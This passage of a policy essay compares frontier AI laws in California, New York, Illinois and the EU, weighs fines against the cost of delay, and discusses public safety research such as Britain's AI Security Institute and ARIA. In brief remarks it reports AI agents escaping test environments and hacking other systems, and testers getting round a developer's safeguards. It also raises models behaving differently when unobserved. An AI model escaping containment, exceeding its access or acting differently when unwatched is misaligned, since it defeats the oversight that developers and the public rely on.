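| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Companies write their own frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Low fines, at most $1 million for a first violation |
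| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Few agreed standards for auditors to apply |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assessment and reduction of serious risks, and cooperation when the European Commission evaluates a model | Unclear how far it covers models still in testing |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A safety framework is a company's own account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under California's law, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, but officials do not set the level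 of safety it must meet, so a company takes less legal risk by promising little.

In the earlier example, a month's delay costs Anthropic $0.57 billion, or about $19 million a day. New York's maximum fine for a first violation equals the cost of a little over an hour's delay. Europe's powers are much stronger. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $17 billion a quarter, the maximum fine is about $2 billion, roughly the cost of three and a half months' delay.

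The Commission has not yet used these powers against a frontier developer. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research. If they are right, Europe can control what a company sells there but not what happens during development.

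Unlike payments, a law can make competitors wait too. In the formula, d is large mainly because customers can switch to a company that did not delay. If every leading developer has to run the same two-week test, each loses much less than it would by running the test alone. This advantage shrinks if foreign or smaller developers escape the law, or if companies keep their best models out of places where it applies.

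Governments can also change their minds about laws. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later, though not those for frontier models. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But legislators must vote to repeal a law, or a judge must overturn it, whereas a president's signature was enough to end Biden's conditions for federal land. Developers therefore have more reason to prepare for a law than for conditions like these, just as carmakers took the Clean Air Act more seriously than the airbag rule.

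### Safety methods that rules cannot order

All these laws depend on someone knowing how to test an AI model for danger and what to do when the test finds some, and often nobody does. Regulators could measure a car's exhaust, but there is no similar measure of whether a model will behave well when there are no signs that it is being watched. A legislature that orders an audit by 2028 can't ensure that researchers will have discovered by then what the auditor should look for.

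The best argument for public funding is that companies will do too little safety research on their own, because much of the benefit goes to others. They also have little reason to publish results that make their own models look dangerous. And research that makes a precaution cheaper does so for every developer, including those that would never accept a grant.

Britain has gone furthest in funding such work. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has a budget of about £66 million a year, roughly what Anthropic earns in half a day. The institute tests models, often before release, and gives away its testing software. In 2025 it also started a £15 million fund for outside research on alignment, or making AI systems do what their developers intend.

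The institute's tests have changed what companies do. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had restructured its safeguards because British and American government testers had found a way round them. OpenAI fixed two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of the American testers reporting them. These are the clearest cases of public money making a leading AI developer's products safer. But both companies had commercial reasons to fix the flaws, and the repairs were apparently quick. The British institute has no legal power to see a model or stop its release, and there is no public evidence that its findings have caused a long delay.

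Another British agency, ARIA, which funds high-risk research, is funding a more speculative approach. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to build systems that can prove mathematically that an AI's actions will stay within agreed limits. AI models can now write much of such a proof, but somebody still has to describe the relevant part of the world in mathematics and define what counts as harm. That may be feasible for an electricity grid, but it is much harder for a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

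Research funding is also vulnerable to changes of government. In 2026 the American testing centre, CAISI, announced new agreements to test frontier models, and days later its staff had to take the web page down without being told why, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). But a government that loses interest in safety cannot easily withdraw methods that researchers have already published, whereas contract terms and grant conditions stop working when officials stop enforcing them.

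The most widely used method from safety research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017, partly to make AI systems follow human wishes. Nearly every developer later adopted it, though no law required it, because it also made chatbots far more useful. Methods that only make a model safer may spread more slowly, as ground-warning devices for airliners did until the FAA required them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also helped start the commercial race that now makes delay so expensive. Private companies paid for the work, so its success is not evidence that governments choose research well.
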